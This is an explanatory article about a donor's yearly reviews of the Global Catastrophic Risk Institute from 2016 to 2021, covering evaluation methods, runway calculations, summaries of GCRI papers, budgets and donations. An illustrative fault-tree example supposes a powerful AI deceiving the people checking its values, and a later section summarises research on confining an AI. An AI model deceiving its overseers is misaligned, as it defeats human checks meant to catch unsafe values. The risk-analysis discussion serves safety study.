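# Larks' evaluations of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, 2016–2021

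## Who Larks and GCRI are, and how the yearly reviews worked

From 2016 to 2021, a donor using the pseudonym Larks published a yearly review of research on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. To help donors decide where to give, Larks compared what each organisation in the field had published that year with what it had spent. One of them was the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small think tank that ran on far less money than most of the others. GCRI did well in the early reviews, and Larks donated to it after the 2016, 2017 and 2018 reviews. By 2021 Larks had less praise for it and donated elsewhere.

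### The think tank and the donor

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011. Its topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good with one's time and money, describes it as a think tank that analyses risks to the survival of human civilisation. Its staff work from several places and have written about nuclear war, asteroid impacts, nanotechnology, the food supply after a disaster, and AI. In 2018 Baum was the only full-time researcher, and a second full-time member joined the following year. GCRI's work on AI is mostly strategy research, meaning non-technical work on how AI may develop, who will shape it and what people should do about it. It does little of the mathematics or machine learning that many other safety groups do.

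Larks, who had a background in institutional investment, likened reviewing AI safety charities to the work of GiveWell, which compares global health charities for donors, and to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies for investors. As far as Larks knew in 2016, nobody had compared the AI safety charities in this way. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had assessed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that does mathematical research, but had not compared it with any alternative. Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford had explained why he chose to donate to MIRI. Larks thought that an FHI researcher could not properly have donated to FHI, so his choice was little help to anyone deciding between the two.

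Six reviews followed, each in December, when many people make their annual donations. The forum copies of the first two have the following year in their titles or URLs. The reviews grew long, and the *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* page lists a reading time of 68 minutes for the 2020 review and 73 for the 2021 review. By then Larks was covering more than twenty organisations in the evenings after work. In 2021 Larks advertised for a research assistant, complaining that collecting scattered information now took time away from analysis.

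### From a pile of papers to a donation

Larks based each review on a year's published papers. Because the reviews came out before the calendar year ended, Larks started and ended each review year a month early, so the 2021 review covered 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021.

Larks then read as many of the papers as time allowed and asked how much new insight each one offered. A paper might improve the understanding of the strategic situation or make progress on a moral question that an AGI (artificial general intelligence, able to do most intellectual work that people can do) would have to face. Larks also asked how replaceable each paper was, because a donor who paid for it had changed little if AI researchers with no particular interest in safety would have written much the same thing anyway.

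Most papers had several authors, often at different institutions, so Larks had to decide how to divide the credit. In 2016 Larks leaned towards the first author and, where someone had two affiliations, preferred the organisation working on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) to the university. In later reviews, Larks filed each paper under the first author's organisation and only listed it under the others. Larks conceded that this could look unfair to groups that bring outsiders into the field. GCRI benefited in 2018, when a paper on the long-term future of civilisation appeared in its section because Baum was the first of fourteen authors.

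Larks then looked at spending. Dividing a year's work by a year's spending shows roughly how much past donors got for their money on average. A new donor needs to know what the next dollar will buy, which can be quite different. Larks worried about this particularly with very small organisations. Their founders are highly motivated and will work for little or nothing, and they have few people to coordinate, so a good record may owe a lot to advantages they would lose as they grew.

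From 2018 Larks also estimated each organisation's runway, the time it could keep going on the money it already had:

runway in years = (cash + pledged funding) ÷ next year's planned budget

AI Impacts, a small Berkeley group that studies when advanced AI may arrive, had about $340,000 at the end of 2021 and planned to spend $650,000 in 2022, which gave it a runway of roughly half a year. In 2018, Larks first subtracted committed annual funding from the budget, which gave organisations with promised income a longer runway than the later formula would have. The 2018 figures are therefore not exactly comparable with later ones. Larks treated all of the figures as a rough sign of urgency.

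In 2018 Larks thought a year's reserves were plenty, and from 2019 allowed about eighteen months. Charities want more, but Larks argued that money held in reserve isn't being put to use, and that a charity with large reserves has less need to convince donors of its value. Larks also considered what happens if a charity wants larger reserves than its donors will fund, and cuts its activities to make the money last. Donors see a smaller budget, conclude that the charity needs smaller reserves, and give less. If this continues, the charity shrinks to nothing and its funding goes to groups that spend sooner. Larks counted this in favour of the donors' position, though the argument assumes that the groups that spend sooner also spend well.

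The reviews mainly compared output with budget, but Larks did this by judgement and did not calculate a ratio or score. GiveWell can estimate years of life gained and an investor can look at profits, but nobody can observe how much a paper has lowered the risk of catastrophe. In both 2017 and 2018, Larks admitted to having again failed to turn charity selection into a science.

This is also why Larks wrote the donation decision in rot13, a simple cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that GCRI becomes TPEV. Applying the shift again restores the text. Anyone can do this in seconds with a free tool, but nobody reads the text by accident. Larks wanted readers to look at the evidence and reach their own conclusions before learning the decision. In 2017 Larks gave a related reason for writing the reviews at all. Nick Beckstead was then probably the most important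 funder of the field, and Larks did not think the field's health should depend on any single person, however capable.

### Rules that helped GCRI and rules that hurt it

Several of Larks' rules suited a group like GCRI. It spent little and published a great deal, so it would do well in any comparison of papers with spending. Larks also gave more weight to track record than to promise, comparing charities to companies, which first raise money from people who know the founders and turn to the general public only once they have results to show. Larks therefore thought that donors without inside knowledge should prefer organisations whose past work they could inspect. GCRI had been running for five years by the first review, and its papers were public, whereas MIRI announced in late 2018 that it would keep most of its results private, which left Larks unable to judge them. GCRI's location also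 helped a little, because Larks thought the field was too concentrated around San Francisco and mildly preferred to fund work elsewhere.

Other rules also reduced the credit GCRI received. Larks gave credit for papers but very little for outreach, meetings or advice, partly because an outsider cannot easily tell what these achieve. Larks said good workshops should lead to papers, which would then earn credit in the usual way. But Baum had named skill at dealing with stakeholders as one of GCRI's main advantages, and from 2019 GCRI also ran a programme advising people who wanted to enter the field. Larks agreed that stakeholder engagement mattered but could not assess it. The comparison therefore left out an important part of what GCRI offered, mainly because it was hard to measure.

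Larks also gave GCRI little credit for work on risks other than AI. Larks did not claim expertise in nuclear war or asteroids, and told readers who cared about those subjects to give GCRI extra credit for them. Only three of the nine GCRI papers Larks discussed in 2018 were mainly about AI, compared with five of the six items in 2021. This rule therefore affected GCRI most in 2018, a year when Larks donated to it, and can hardly explain the cooler reception in 2021.

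Larks also repeated firm views on policy year after year. Larks argued that governments settle technical questions by consulting experts and listening to interested parties, so no useful policy will emerge unless leading AI researchers agree. Pushing for regulation before then may make that agreement harder to reach, because researchers will see the campaigners as opponents of progress, like those who fought genetically modified food, and will treat any rules as a burden to evade. Larks could think of only one field, nuclear power, where scientists had been fairly content with punitive safety rules, and many of the people who first raised the alarm there were scientists themselves. Larks concluded that policy outreach to the general public was probably harmful on balance.

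A commenter on the 2016 review objected that this argument makes more sense if things are already going well. Someone who expects the present course to end badly has reason to take bigger gambles, and may think that success requires much of the population to understand the danger. Both Larks and the commenter relied mostly on general impressions. The argument is strongest against public campaigns, and GCRI's outreach went mainly to governments and other institutions. However, Larks also distrusted direct pressure on governments. The same reasoning allowed for GCRI papers on how to raise safety with AI developers without putting them off.

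Larks' standard for strategy research tightened more than any other over the period. Larks always rated mathematical work highly, because new theorems build on old ones and mainstream researchers can more easily recognise its quality. "Mankind cannot live on strategy white papers alone," Larks wrote in 2016, but the same review treated good strategy papers as valuable and hard to replace. In 2018 Larks gave them less weight because fewer were changing the reviewer's own views. The 2018 review also set out a simple model of how the field succeeds, in which researchers attract new people by identifying interesting problems, attract more through the prestige of solving them, and then repeat the cycle. The only strategy papers with a place in this cycle were technical comparisons of different approaches to making AI safe. By 2019 Larks also suspected that people already interested in AI safety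 would produce strategy research anyway, and counted this against the whole category, although being hard to replace had counted in favour of GCRI's papers in 2016.

Judging a paper by whether it changes the mind of someone who has read hundreds of others is a severe test, and not obviously the right one for work meant to inform officials or newcomers. Larks also noticed a different problem. As a non-expert, Larks found strategy papers much easier to evaluate than technical ones, but believed the technical ones were worth more. Larks was therefore most confident in judging the kind of work Larks considered less valuable, and GCRI produced a lot of it.

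Larks was also sceptical of attempts to link long-term risks from AI with present-day concerns such as unemployment, self-driving cars and biased algorithms. Some GCRI papers made this link.

### Disclosures and conflicts of interest

Larks showed drafts to the organisations under review, and GCRI saw one in 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2021. This gave GCRI a chance to correct mistakes, though the practice was partly a courtesy and had limits as a safeguard. Larks left FHI out of the 2017 review at its request, apart from a brief mention of some papers. In 2018 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research groups, asked Larks after publication to remove its section, and Larks reluctantly did so. Larks also said that the reviews mostly followed the academic custom of not commenting on weak work. So when a GCRI paper received one neutral sentence, readers could not be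 sure whether Larks thought little of it or had run out of time.

Larks had friends at many of the organisations but declared in 2017 that there were none at GCRI, and said much the same in 2018, so friendship is unlikely to explain the early praise. Larks suggested that readers worried about bias give extra weight to the groups without such ties, while bearing in mind that Larks also knew less about them. In 2018, Larks disclosed that GCRI had shared some things in confidence that may have affected the overall conclusion. Larks could not say what they were, so readers could not fully check that year's verdict.

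In 2016 Larks strongly criticised Open Philanthropy because its staff had personal ties to the people at MIRI they were assessing. In 2019 Larks had conflicts of interest too, and so declined to judge grants made by Open Philanthropy or by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of GCRI's funders. By 2021 Larks had too many conflicts for this to be practical. Larks was ethically bound not to disclose them all individually, so readers could not find out whether the GCRI section was affected, and Larks told them to assume that any organisation in the review might be.

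## What Larks made of GCRI's papers

Larks wrote between a sentence and a paragraph on each GCRI paper. The warmest comments were in the 2016 review, on a paper about persuading AI developers to care about safety and another about how a very capable AI could cause a catastrophe.

### The two papers Larks praised in 2016

In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, which Larks read as a preprint, Baum (2017) treated safety as a problem of motivating AI developers to choose safe designs when their field mostly aims at more capable ones. Extrinsic measures, such as rules and payments, push researchers towards beneficial AI even if they do not want to build it, while intrinsic measures make them want to build it. Baum thought intrinsic measures mattered at least as much, partly because whether a rule works can depend on researchers' attitudes.

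This is why Baum objected to talk of an "AI arms race". Developers who believe they are in a race have a reason to hurry, and they start to see time spent on safety as a way to lose. He also pointed to the military and the car industry as possible sources of a safety culture. Larks reported being significantly influenced by the paper, and a year later still called its criticisms of arms-race language "insightful, convincing and actionable". Larks was already sympathetic, believing that nothing useful would happen in policy until leading AI researchers agreed. Still, Larks credited few other GCRI papers with a change of mind.

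The other paper, Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), was more formal. It applied fault trees, a standard tool of engineering risk analysis, to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every respect. A fault tree starts with the disaster at the top and branches down into the events that would produce it. Where several events must all happen, the analyst puts them in order and multiplies their probabilities, calculating each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Where any one of several events is enough, the analyst subtracts from one the probability that none of them happens.

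A simplified branch with invented numbers shows how this works. In this example, a powerful AI causes a catastrophe only if its builders fail to give it acceptable values, it fails to develop such values by itself, and people fail to notice in time. The first two failures each have a probability of 0.5. People might fail to notice because nobody checks (0.2) or because the AI deceives those who do (0.3). If these are independent, the chance of not noticing is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.44, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.11. If better tests cut the chance of deception to 0.1, the chance of catastrophe falls to 0.07. An analyst can use the tree to compare safety measures that act at different points.

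Larks called this a very methodical approach and thought that people in the AI industry would not have written either paper, which made both hard to replace. Larks did not discuss the model's weaknesses. A tree contains only the routes its makers have thought of, and nobody has good data for most of the numbers. Barrett and Baum made the fairly modest claim that their tree was a foundation for later estimates.

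### Surveys and overviews

For the 2017 review, Larks read Baum's *Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. Baum searched academic papers, conference proceedings, project websites and the press for groups trying to build AGI. He found 45 projects in 30 countries and recorded, among other things, each one's size, institution, stated goals, military connections and engagement with safety. Larks admired the effort and found the survey very informative, but wondered how much of it would be new to insiders.

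Larks' main criticism was that the survey did too little to separate serious contenders from the rest. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seemed to Larks dramatically more capable than many of the small groups listed. Larks also noticed that Baum had marked the safety engagement of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, as "unspecified", although researchers at the Australian National University had written many safety papers based on it. Baum relied on what projects had published about themselves, so such gaps were likely.

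McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72 projects in 37 countries. The two totals are weak evidence that the field grew, because a second search can turn up projects that the first one missed. In the 2021 review, Larks highlighted the finding that for-profit projects professed ethical or humanitarian aims more often than academic ones did. Larks thought the classification partly subjective but knew of nothing else like it apart from Baum's earlier survey. The lack of similar work by others counts in the survey's favour for a donor.

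Larks' most favourable comment of 2018 was on *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, in which Baum and thirteen co-authors sorted possible futures into four groups: civilisation stays roughly as it is, suffers a catastrophe, changes radically through technology, or spreads into space. Larks found the paper detailed despite its enormous scope, compared it to *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on advanced AI, and said it had "a strong claim to becoming the default reference" on its subject.

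Baum, who comments on the Effective Altruism Forum as SethBaum, has described it as more of a consensus paper, in which he had to hold back his bolder claims. The co-authors did agree on one contentious conclusion, that extinction may not be categorically worse than very large disasters that leave survivors, because most of the long-term future is lost anyway if the survivors never rebuild. Larks did not discuss this, although it bears directly on how much a donor should value GCRI's work on nuclear war and other risks that some people would probably survive.

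Larks judged two introductory pieces from 2017 mostly by who would read them. *Global Catastrophes: The Most Extreme Risks* was a book chapter, and Larks hoped it would convince people who had bought the book for other reasons. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* was for a colloquium on catastrophic risk, where the audience already cared about the subject. Larks thought it had too little on AI to persuade those who worried only about other dangers, but Baum has said that the paper set out a research agenda and was never meant to offer many original conclusions.

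### Two arguments that did not persuade Larks

Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* addressed the dispute between people worried about present-day AI and people worried about AGI. He thought the more important division was between those who build AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. Both factions want AI to benefit society, he argued, so they could work together on professional norms, policy and technical research that would improve AI of any kind. He added that it would often help to talk about near-term AI, because researchers and officials are more interested in it.

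Larks could not see why anyone would accept the deal. People worried about AGI did not spend much time attacking near-term concerns, so they had little to give up. Larks thought getting people focused on near-term concerns to stop criticising worries about AGI would be about as hard as converting them.

Baum later wrote that the idea had held up quite well. He pointed to a large grant for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which works on current policy with an eye to the long term, and to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on near-term threats led by two institutes best known for studying existential risk. He said he did not know whether GCRI had influenced any of this. In these cases people with long-term concerns chose to work on near-term problems, so Baum was right that the two could be combined, but the cases do not show that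 critics of long-term concerns became less critical, which was the part Larks doubted. Larks was lukewarm about the 2018 report because it barely touched on existential risk and seemed useful mainly for building credibility.

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* had a more mixed reception. Some researchers hope to avoid choosing an AI's ethics by having it learn and follow society's combined views. The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Baum argued that society has no single combined view to discover. Designers must first decide whose views count (he called this standing), how to measure them, and how to combine them. Each decision changes the result, so on Larks' reading the designers might as well pick an ethical system directly.

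Larks answered with the law of large numbers. Suppose a moral question has a correct answer, and each person's view equals that answer plus a random error of typical size σ. If the errors are independent and average zero, the average of n people's views will usually be off by only about σ/√n. On a scale where individuals are typically off by 20 points, the average of 10,000 people's views would be off by about 0.2. Averaging could therefore find the right answer even if nobody could check it.

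Averaging works only if people's errors are independent. If everyone shares a prejudice that shifts their answers by 5 points, the average will be off by 5 points however many people take part. The designers also have to decide whom to include, and averaging cannot settle whether animals or future generations should count. Larks largely accepted this point, liked the discussion of standing best, and thought the question needed a philosophical answer because machine learning could not provide one. Larks rejected part of the argument but judged the paper favourably overall.

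### Complaints about politics

Larks added that *Social Choice Ethics* showed its author's left-wing views rather strongly for a paper so concerned about designers' biases. In 2018, Larks made a similar complaint about two papers on public debate over superintelligence.

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, Baum considered whether companies might promote doubt about the dangers of AI to protect their profits, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies had done about other dangers. He accepted that most of the doubt so far looked like honest intellectual disagreement. But he thought corporations could have a strong motive to exploit it, and that they would probably succeed, because the subject is uncertain and there are many sincere sceptics.

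Larks found the risk plausible and urged care in accusing opponents of bad faith. Larks mainly objected that Baum had left out regulatory capture, where an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. A company may gain from playing down a danger, but an established company may also gain from playing it up if the resulting rules keep out competitors. Larks thought that omitting this second possibility made the discussion somewhat partisan, and noted that virtually all the bad actors in both papers were right-wing groups.

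Baum had a reason to choose the campaigns over tobacco and global warming as examples, since they are unusually well documented. But this does not fill the gap in the analysis, and Larks' criticism on this point seems right.

The companion paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, surveyed ways to stop false claims from spreading and to correct those that do. Baum drew heavily on psychology and on research into misinformation about global warming, and emphasized prevention because people often cling to false beliefs even after correction. Larks thought the material on correction generally quite sophisticated but doubted some of the methods, again arguing that popular or government pressure would not do much for AI safety. Baum also meant the advice for AI education and for building agreement among experts, which Larks considered the main route to success, so the doubt applies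 to only part of the paper.

Larks' last complaint was about GCRI's statement on the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Larks wrote two sentences about it, noting that it condemned the attack and calling its link to global genocide "a bit of a stretch". There is a case for GCRI taking an interest, though not necessarily for talking of genocide after one riot. Baum had earlier named totalitarianism as a possible global catastrophe that need not kill large numbers of people, and political violence in a nuclear-armed democracy is at least relevant to that.

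Larks had political views too, and called the event a protest where GCRI's title called it an insurrection. Larks did not single out GCRI, having made similar remarks about work from Cambridge and Georgetown.

### Bostrom, Goertzel and the evaluator's own opinion

Larks' most technical objection was to *Modelling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement about Artificial Intelligence*, by Baum, Barrett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They took a published dispute between Bostrom, who thinks superintelligence could easily be disastrous, and Ben Goertzel, an AGI developer who is more hopeful. They reduced it to three points: how well people could evaluate an AI's values, whether people could build an AI with desirable values, and whether an AI might develop desirable values by itself. Then they turned each man's written views into probabilities and weighted them by how likely he was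 to be right.

The numbers below are invented, and belong to an imaginary pessimist and optimist. As in the simplified branch above, catastrophe requires all three failures.

| Failure | Pessimist | Optimist | Pessimist's total after adopting the optimist's figure on this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do not detect bad values | 0.9 | 0.5 | 36% |
| People do not build in good values | 0.8 | 0.4 | 32% |
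| The AI does not develop good values itself | 0.9 | 0.3 | 22% |

Multiplying down the columns gives the pessimist a total risk of about 65% and the optimist 6%. An evaluator who gives the pessimist a weight w, meaning the probability that the pessimist is right, gets

combined risk = w × 0.648 + (1 − w) × 0.06

With equal weights the answer is about 35%. With three-quarters of the weight on the pessimist it is 50%, and with a quarter it is 21%.

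Larks admitted being a bit confused by this last step. By the law of total probability, a person's probability for an event must equal the average of its probabilities under each possibility, weighted by how likely that person thinks each possibility is. The formula applies this law, so its result is just the evaluator's own opinion. The two experts' estimates limit the result to between 6% and 65%, and the evaluator chooses where in that range it falls. Someone who already believes the risk is 20% can get that answer by setting w at about 0.24.

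This is correct about the arithmetic, so nobody should cite the combined figure as a finding about AI. However, the paper is presented as a demonstration of methods for modelling disagreement, meant to show how far the estimate moves when the experts differ and what that implies for decisions. The last column of the table shows this without using any weights. If the pessimist adopted the optimist's view on the third question, the pessimist's risk estimate would fall from 65% to 22%, a bigger drop than either of the other questions could produce. With these numbers, research on that question would do the most to change the pessimist's estimate.

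The exercise can also reveal an inconsistency. An evaluator who averages the experts separately on each question gets 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, which multiply to 25%, but averaging the experts' totals gives 35%. The results differ because averaging the totals assumes that one expert is right about everything, while averaging each question lets each expert be right about some things. Few people have settled beliefs detailed enough to say in advance which assumption they hold. The law of total probability gives an evaluator's opinion only if that opinion was already consistent.

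The authors applied their model to confinement, which means restricting an AI's contact with the outside world. They found that the best strength of confinement depended on how well people could evaluate an AI's values relative to how well they could build in desirable ones. Larks' objection does not affect this policy result. The weaker part of the paper is probably the earlier step, where the authors turned two philosophical positions into exact probabilities. Larks described that step without criticising it.

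### Asteroids, nuclear war and food

Larks did not claim to be qualified to judge most of GCRI's work on other risks. To Larks, the early papers on feeding people after a disaster seemed valuable, and the 2018 papers on nuclear war seemed diligent, with an interesting database of occasions when war nearly broke out. In its plans for 2019, GCRI described one of the nuclear war papers as a detailed model of the threats survivors would face, and an asteroid paper as a critique of simplistic attempts to measure the severity of disasters short of extinction. Larks got one new idea from the asteroid paper, that a government might mistake an impact for a nuclear attack and start a war, but could not tell how original the rest was.

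Larks was more willing to object when a paper dealt with economics. Barrett's 2017 paper on the value of information about catastrophic risks developed an elaborate method for comparing costs and benefits, but applied it to only a few measures against nuclear war and comets. Larks wanted to see it applied more widely. Larks was also surprised at how little value Steven Umbrello and Baum, in their 2018 paper on nanotechnology, placed on making the world much richer.

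### Fewer opinions after 2018

From 2019 Larks mostly summarised GCRI's papers. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks* drew on the history of biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. Larks noted that it dealt with expert consensus and vested interests, but did not evaluate it. This was odd, because Larks' own views on policy rested on the same kind of history. In reply to a review, Baum disputed Larks' claim that scientists were fairly content with strict nuclear regulation. He said many were not, and suggested the rules on recombinant DNA as a better example of regulation that scientists had accepted.

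The 2020 review was a little livelier. Larks enjoyed learning from a paper on asteroid defence that inaccurate disaster films had helped to interest Congress in the subject, and that many astronomers had been relatively opposed to it. But when Baum returned to the idea of uniting the near-term and long-term camps in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Larks summarised the paper in two sentences and repeated none of the objections from 2017.

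In 2021 Larks described four of the six items without evaluating them. Andrea Owe and Baum wrote about sustainability, environmental ethics, and why AI ethics should give some weight to animals, which followed on from the question of standing that Larks had liked four years earlier. Robert de Neufville and Baum applied economists' ways of classifying collective action problems to AI. GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence* page also lists a 2021 paper on corporate governance by Peter Cihon, Jonas Schuett and Baum, which Larks' GCRI section did not comment on.

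Larks tended not to discuss weak work, so the silence is hard to interpret. The reviews from 2018 onwards offer a better clue, because in them Larks marked favourite papers with a stock sentence calling them excellent. No GCRI paper received it, even in 2018, when Larks was still donating. The low value Larks put on strategy research only partly explains this, because a 2019 paper on economic growth and existential risk and a 2021 paper on competition law both received the sentence, though neither was about the technical side of AI safety.

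## Output per dollar, room for funding and Larks' donations

None of the five entries on Larks' list of the most valuable work of 2016 came from GCRI. Larks still donated to GCRI, and its very low running costs counted in its favour.

### A small budget

The table shows what GCRI and three other organisations spent in each year from 2015 to 2021 except 2019. CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, resembles GCRI in that it studies several kinds of catastrophe and writes mostly about strategy. Its figures for 2017 and 2018, and the 2017 figure for AI Impacts, are approximate annual budgets. A dash marks a missing figure.

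| Year | GCRI | MIRI | CSER | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $98,000 | $1.65 million | – | – |
| 2016 | $170,000 | $1.75 million | – | – |
| 2017 | $117,000 | $1.9 million | £750,000 | $60,000 |
| 2018 | $140,000 | – | $1 million | $90,000 |
| 2020 | $300,000 | $7.5 million | $854,000 | $280,000 |
| 2021 | $415,000 | about $7.5 million | $1.3 million | $240,000 |

GCRI spent about a tenth as much as MIRI in 2016 and a sixteenth as much in 2017. Its spending fell by almost a third between those years, apparently because its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security had ended. Larks thought GCRI unusually prolific for its size and called its 2017 spending "shockingly low considering their productivity", though AI Impacts spent about half as much.

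GCRI's spending understates the cost of its papers. Larks credited it with the whole of *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, but some of Baum's co-authors worked at FHI and other institutes, which presumably paid for their time. Getting this work for free is an achievement from a donor's point of view. But it makes past spending a poor guide to what more money would buy, since a larger budget would not necessarily bring in more co-authors whom GCRI does not have to pay.

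### Was CSER's budget ten times as large?

In the 2017 review, Larks found GCRI's productivity especially noteworthy compared with CSER's, "given the order of magnitude of difference in budget size". That description is roughly right, since CSER's £750,000 was worth about $1 million at the time, or 8.6 times what GCRI spent.

However, Larks was mainly interested in AI, and estimated that a bit less than half of CSER's budget went on it. That would be perhaps $450,000. Three of the six GCRI papers Larks discussed that year were mainly about AI, and if spending was split in the same way, GCRI spent a little under $60,000 on the subject. On those figures, CSER spent nearly eight times as much on AI as GCRI did, so the claim holds up reasonably well. It holds up less well if CSER's AI budget is compared with GCRI's whole budget, since the ratio is then only about four to one.

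The output figures in this comparison are less reliable. In 2016 Larks criticised CSER for publishing nothing online over several years. CSER's first employee replied in a comment on the 2017 review that its first researcher had arrived only in autumn 2015, and that papers were just beginning to get through peer review. A young institute pays its researchers for a year or two before their papers appear, so dividing one year's papers by the same year's spending understates its output per dollar.

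In 2018, Larks discussed nine papers from GCRI and eight pieces of work from CSER, including a popular book and a modification for a computer game. Dividing each budget by these counts gives about $16,000 per item for GCRI and $125,000 for CSER. Larks did not make this calculation, and it counts a short introduction the same as a long study. CSER also spent money on work that Larks did not credit, such as advising the British government. Still, CSER's items would have had to be worth about eight times as much on average to match GCRI's output per dollar, and nothing in Larks' comments suggests that they were.

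The spending gap then narrowed, with CSER spending about seven times as much as GCRI in 2018 but only three times as much in 2021. Donors therefore had less reason to choose GCRI for its low costs.

### Why GCRI wanted more money in 2018

In late 2018 GCRI was trying to raise $1.5 million to cover the next three years. This would have allowed it to spend about $500,000 a year, more than three times what it was spending then. It had about $280,000 in hand. How long that would last depended on which budget one used:

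$280,000 ÷ $140,000 = 2 years at the 2018 rate of spending

$280,000 ÷ $500,000 = 0.56 years, or just under seven months, at the target rate

By Larks' standard of a year's reserves, GCRI had $140,000 more than it needed to continue as it was and $220,000 less than it needed to grow as planned. Whether a donor considered GCRI short of money therefore depended on whether they thought it should grow.

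Most of the $280,000 had also just arrived, in a single donation of $250,000. Without it GCRI would have had about $30,000, enough for less than three months even at its existing size. Larks wondered whether it was fair to count the donation, because charities look better funded as December goes on and some other organisations had reported their finances before GCRI received it.

Larks didn't settle on one figure for GCRI's runway, but concluded that GCRI had been shorter of money than most other organisations and probably still was. It was in little danger of closing, though, because many of its staff worked part time and it could cut costs more easily than an organisation with a large payroll. Donations that winter therefore mostly funded expansion.

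GCRI planned to employ its three key staff full time and use some of the remaining money to hire others. Larks thought that giving existing researchers more hours was a relatively low-risk way to grow. GCRI already knew these people and did not have to find or train them, and donors could read what they had written. A new employee might turn out badly and would take time to manage.

But Baum did a large majority of GCRI's work in 2018, and he was already full time. Extra hours would therefore have to come from people who had so far produced much less. They may have produced less because they had less time, in which case the plan was sound, but nobody could tell from the total number of papers whether that was the reason.

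Larks also worried more generally, first in 2016, that small organisations lose their early advantages as they grow. GCRI had not reached this stage, but Larks believed MIRI and FHI were past it, since their best work of 2016 came from people other than their founders.

Suppose, for illustration, that GCRI had raised its annual budget from $140,000 to $500,000 and doubled its output from nine papers a year to eighteen. Its average cost per paper would have risen from about $16,000 to $28,000, which still looks cheap compared with CSER. But the extra $360,000 would have bought only nine more papers, at $40,000 each, so donors who funded the expansion would have got much less for their money than the average suggested. To keep its original cost per paper, GCRI would have had to publish 32 papers a year.

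Larks had also warned in 2016 against judging an organisation mainly by its newest employees, as Open Philanthropy had tried to do with MIRI. New people can all do good work while the founders produce less, perhaps because they now spend their time managing. For GCRI, this meant watching both whether Baum kept writing at the same rate and what his colleagues did with their extra hours.

### What happened when it grew

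GCRI grew, but more slowly than it had hoped. It spent $715,000 over 2020 and 2021, compared with the $1 million it had planned for two years at its target rate. The GCRI section of Larks' 2021 review had six items, three fewer than in 2018, although GCRI's spending had nearly tripled.

This looks like the decline Larks had feared, but part of it comes from the shift towards AI. The table counts only work mainly about AI, the subject Larks based the donations on.

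| Review | GCRI spending | Items mainly about AI | Spending per AI item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $117,000 | 3 | $39,000 |
| 2018 | $140,000 | 3 | $47,000 |
| 2021 | $415,000 | 5 | $83,000 |

On this count, the cost per item rose by about three-quarters between 2018 and 2021. It more than quadrupled if items on all subjects are counted. Larks also listed, outside the GCRI section, two 2021 papers that Baum had co-written, one on corporate governance and one on certification. Including them would lower the 2021 figure to about $59,000. By then GCRI was also spending money on its advising programme, for which Larks gave it almost no credit.

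These numbers are small, and a couple of papers finished a month earlier or later would change them noticeably. GCRI seems to have become more expensive for what it published on AI, but that doesn't mean its expansion failed. AI Impacts had more trouble. It spent $316,000 in 2019, against a plan of about $360,000, then shrank, and had only one or two people for most of 2021. Larks had considered AI Impacts' plan riskier than GCRI's because it depended on hiring new staff, and this evidence supports that judgment.

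GCRI also looked less short of money. At the end of 2021 it had about $600,000 in cash and pledges and planned to spend $350,000 in 2022:

$600,000 ÷ $350,000 = 1.7 years

Larks' standard was by now about eighteen months, and GCRI was slightly above it, partly because it planned to spend less. At its 2021 rate of spending, the same money would have lasted a little over 1.4 years, slightly below the standard. Robert de Neufville, a GCRI researcher, left that December, which may explain some of the cut.

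Larks had warned that donors may mistake such cuts for a smaller need. One year's plan is too little evidence that this happened to GCRI, but the 1.7 years of runway is also weak evidence that GCRI had no use for more money. In 2018 Larks had discussed what GCRI could do with a larger budget. The 2021 finance paragraph covered spending, reserves and runway, but not that question. Larks' earlier praise for GCRI's output relative to its budget was also absent.

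### Where Larks gave

Decoded from rot13, the four decisions below give no amounts.

| Review | GCRI's stated reserves | Where Larks gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more to MIRI, and a smaller donation to GCRI |
| 2017 | – | Significant donations to MIRI and GCRI, and a much smaller one to AI Impacts |
| 2018 | $280,000 | The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and GCRI |
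| 2021 | $600,000 | The Long-Term Future Fund |

In 2016 Larks was more confident that FHI's research would be useful, but thought MIRI's was harder to replace. Larks gave no separate reason for the smaller donation to GCRI. A small donation could still matter a good deal to GCRI, since $10,000 would have been about 6% of its spending that year, compared with about 0.6% of MIRI's.

GCRI moved up to a "significant" donation in 2017 partly because some other organisations were unavailable. FHI would have been a strong candidate, but it had asked Larks to leave it out. CHAI, a Berkeley research centre that works mostly on machine learning, was not looking for money. The main choices left were MIRI, GCRI, CSER and AI Impacts. Larks thought MIRI was nearly irreplaceable but harder to judge than the year before, because it had published nothing as impressive as its best paper of 2016. GCRI, by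 contrast, had plenty of papers that an outsider could read.

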